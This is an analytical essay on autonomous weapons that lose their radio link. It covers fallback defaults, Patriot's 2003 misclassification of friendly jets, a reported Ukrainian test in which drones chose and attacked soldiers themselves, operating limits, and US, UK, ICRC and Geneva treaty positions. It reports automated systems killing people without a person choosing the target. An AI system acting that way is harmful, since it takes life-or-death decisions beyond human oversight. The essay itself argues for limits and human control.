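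(Some drones in Ukraine trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect. The fibre limits their range and can snag, so it is little help to a jet or to a vehicle on a long patrol.)

### What the machine does when contact is lost

Somebody has to decide before the mission what the machine will do without a link. There are five main options.

| Default | What the machine does | What can go wrong |
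|---|---|---|
| Return | Goes back to a stored position | A jammer defeats the mission; the machine may lead the enemy to its crew; it needs navigation signals that the enemy may also be jamming |
| Loiter | Waits for the link to come back | It runs down its fuel or battery and gives the enemy time to find it |
| Self-disable | Lands, stops, disarms or destroys itself | The army loses the machine; it may fall on somebody; the enemy may capture it |
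| Continue on a pre-approved target | Attacks what a person chose earlier | The target or its surroundings may have changed |
| Search freely | Attacks anything in an area that fits a target profile | Nobody has looked at the particular people or objects it attacks |

The first three options mostly endanger the machine and its mission, while the last two shift much of the danger to people near the target. An army that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to prefer the last two.

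Returning home can also go badly wrong. In December 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone almost intact. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's link and then fed it false satellite-navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran while returning home. American officials blamed a malfunction, and outsiders can't settle which account is true. The attack is plausible in principle, because a machine that returns by itself has to rely on its own estimate of where home is.

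Ukraine has officially chosen the compromise of letting a drone continue its attack on a pre-approved target. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a trial in which seven companies each had to fly a drone 2 kilometres and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. The pilot then let go of the controls and the drone finished the attack alone. The ministry says that a human still decides on each strike, and that successful strikes with such guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of the year.

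A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 500 metres to its target in 25 seconds. Suppose that each minute there is a 1% chance of a change that would make the strike wrong, such as the crew getting out to surrender. The chance of such a change before impact is about 0.4% if a person approves the target when the drone is 500 metres away, and 26% if they approve it before a 30-minute flight. An army that wants to limit this risk should therefore limit how old an approval may be, as well as requiring a person to choose the target. It can allow a much older approval for a bridge than for a truck.

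Craig Smith argues in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that drones needing a person to choose the target are closer to full autonomy than most policymakers have wanted to admit. These drones can already navigate, keep going under jamming and complete the strike. Moving from the fourth row of the table to the fifth may take little more than a software change.

The enemy can also trigger whichever default the army has chosen. If drones return when they lose contact, one jammer can protect a whole depot. If they search freely, jamming them over a town may start them searching among its inhabitants, and the side that launched them will be accountable for the result. Armies can reduce both risks by combining defaults. A drone might continue only if a person approved the target within the last minute. Otherwise, it would loiter for two minutes and then return by a route that avoids its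 crew.

### Patriot in 2003

Human fallback can fail even when the person is sitting at the machine. Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks and recommends what to shoot down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in March. According to the 2004 findings of the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered missiles from all over the world instead of those that Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment didn't respond to the battery's query, most likely because of a power failure. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its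 way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about the surrounding airspace.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting his aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

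In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It judged the defence against missiles a substantial success, but found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust it. Operating this way suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

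As with the patrol robot's false alarms, that difference strongly affects what share of the software's detections are wrong. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 sorties would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the "missiles" it detected would be friendly aircraft. In a war with 1,000 enemy missiles and 1,000 sorties, the same software would produce practically no false ones.

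The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. Those changes are essential, because the Tornado's crew died even though people were supervising the battery. A supervisor who sees only the machine's classification and has a minute to act can do little except accept it. To reject it, he needs independent information, such as a list of friendly flights, and permission to wait. Waiting is also risky, since a real anti-radiation missile might have killed the Patriot crew.

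### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In the Ukrainian test, drones attacked without a person choosing the targets. The test used the last default in the table from the start. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. It became public on 10 June 2026 in a New Scientist interview with the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy.

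By Kokhanovskyy's account, ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which onboard software searched for targets and attacked them. The drones had no link to an operator and sent no video. Ukrainian pilots later flew other drones over the area, found what he called "a couple of soldiers, one truck", and concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026).

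The test is plausible, since the necessary technology existed in 2024, but there is little public evidence of its outcome. The account comes from one man with a business interest in drones, who gave it at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Nobody watched the attacks, and in a heavily contested area other weapons could have caused the deaths. Two soldiers and a truck account for only about three of the ten drones, unless several hit the same target. The rest may have crashed, missed or struck something that the later flights didn't find.

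The test therefore can't show how accurately the drones chose their targets. Measuring that would require a record of everyone and everything they saw but did not attack, as well as what they hit. If we trust Kokhanovskyy, the test is good evidence only that somebody was willing to try this.

Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, according to Tom's Hardware, though officials indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. According to Small Wars Journal, flying without a constant link has become fairly common in Ukraine, and the reported novelty was letting the machine choose targets as well. The Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 seems to have worked in a similar way, but against a type of object.

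### Making the world smaller

An army can restrict an autonomous weapon to situations where few surprises are likely, instead of preparing it for every surprise. It does this by giving the weapon a narrow operational design domain, which specifies where the weapon may act, for how long, against what, and whether civilians may be present.

Area and duration have the most predictable effect. Say that in some district a civilian enters each square kilometre once every 50 hours on average. A weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for two hours can expect

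10 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.4

civilians to enter its area, which means a 33% chance of at least one. If it searches one square kilometre for 15 minutes, the expected number is 0.005 and the chance about 0.5%. The calculation doesn't assume that the weapon can recognise a civilian. It does assume that the average holds for that quarter of an hour, which it won't if shelling has just driven the people of the next village into the fields. It also leaves out anyone who was already there at the start.

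A time limit is probably the hardest for an enemy to defeat, because a clock inside the drone needs no outside signal. A geographic limit depends on knowing where the drone is, and an enemy who jams the drone's link will often jam or fake satellite navigation too. A drone that estimates its position from its own movements, with an error of 1% of the distance flown, may be 100 metres off after 10 kilometres, so its programmed boundary should lie at least 100 metres inside the approved area.

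Limits on target type help most with targets such as warships. But the weapon still has to recognise them, so camouflage and decoys can undermine this limit. Limits on civilian presence are easiest to meet far out at sea and hardest in towns. They also require up-to-date information, because an area that was empty in the morning may not be empty in the afternoon.

Narrow limits make a weapon less useful. A drone that may attack only tanks in one valley for 15 minutes will often find none, and the enemy can wait until the time is up. Narrow limits also don't prevent every surprise. Patriot defended fixed places against a few kinds of threat, and a broken transponder was still enough for it to classify a Tornado as a missile. But a smaller area and a shorter time reduce the harm a weapon can do before somebody notices it has gone wrong.

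### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) makes some of these limits American policy. It requires realistic testing to ensure that a weapon works as expected against an adaptive enemy who uses practical countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

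Under jamming, the second choice is unavailable and the weapon has to stop. This rule works well for limits the weapon can measure, such as 15 minutes or a line on a map, but less well for surprises, which a weapon like Scenario Zero's jet may not detect.

The first version of the Pentagon's directive, from 2012, already listed jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists reported. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost its link, the directive barred it from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised person had not already chosen.

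But the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when there is an urgent military need. Exempt systems can still kill the wrong people, as Patriot did. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits.

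Small Wars Journal argues that "appropriate" remains ambiguous where the enemy contests the radio spectrum, and recommends a memorandum clarifying when people may be out of the loop. The directive's scope is also disputed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that tighter definitions would be enough.

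A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS. The update was still pending in late July, and the deadline was 3 September, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 wording. Yearly reviews should help the rules keep up with the technology, but they also make the rules easier to loosen during a war.

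### British policy and the ICRC's limits

Britain uses different words for a similar approach. British military rules of November 2024, quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website, set a standard of "appropriate human oversight". The wider policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, uses the term "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. Britain opposes weapons that lack such involvement but accepts that people can exercise control by setting a system's operating limits in advance, without supervising it in real time.

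The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to regulate other systems to keep them under human control, according to Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that the first ban covers weapons whose operator can't predict the outcome of using force. For the remaining systems, the ICRC recommends limiting their targets and the duration, area and scale of their use, using them only where civilians are absent, and supervising them so that a person can step in and switch them off.

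| | US directive | UK policy | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons that target people | Possible after review | No separate ban | Banned |
| Unpredictable behaviour | Testing must make harmful failures unlikely | Human involvement must suit the context | Banned |
| Limits on area and time | Must match the commander's intentions | One way to exercise control | Required |
| Who can change the rule | The US government | The UK government | States, by amending a treaty |

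The ICRC's proposal would ban the Bakhmut test because the drones targeted people. The American directive could allow such a weapon if it passed testing and legal review and received senior approval. Britain could allow it only if choosing an area and launching ten drones into it counts as enough human involvement, and British officials could reasonably disagree about that.

"Unpredictable" is also hard to define for machines in an open world. A strict definition would cover nearly every learned system, since nobody can foresee all the situations such a system will meet. A workable rule would need to specify how much uncertainty is acceptable, under which limits and on what evidence. The tests described earlier could supply some of that evidence.

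### The treaty talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

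The states instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss chair called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of delay. Permission to draft a text is some progress, but the hardest disagreement is still unresolved.

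Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 supporters, though JURIST describes them as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Most participating governments argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

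Jamming strengthens their argument. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who also favours a treaty, points out that once a drone loses contact, liability depends only on what people did before launch. Its software was trained to recognise a category of target, without data on the specific target. International criminal law ties guilt to a person's intent, so a commander whose drone unforeseeably kills someone is unlikely to face prosecution. He criticises the experts' latest draft for leaving this gap and for assigning no responsibility to the companies that build the systems.

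Russia answered that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and it has argued before that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia's point about existing law has some merit, because a commander who launches a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers already breaks that law. But existing law doesn't specify how large an area a weapon may operate in, or how long a drone may search without contact, so two armies can accept the same general duty and set very different limits.

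Critics of a treaty also doubt that it would work. Small Wars Journal warns that adversaries might ignore or get around a total ban, and recommends international standards for testing and accountability instead. The ICRC proposes limits rather than a total ban, but these would also be hard to enforce because a jammed drone's actions are difficult to verify. A binding rule could require each weapon to keep a protected record of its sensor data and actions, but that record is often destroyed with the weapon.

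Governments have no common definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, so even agreeing on what to regulate is difficult. A vague definition would let each army decide that its own drones fall outside a treaty.

The history of landmines partly supports both sides. When consensus talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban in the 1990s, willing states negotiated one elsewhere and signed it in Ottawa in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the production and trade of antipersonnel mines fell sharply. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face the same pressure, especially if an enemy that had not joined had drones that kept attacking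 after losing contact.
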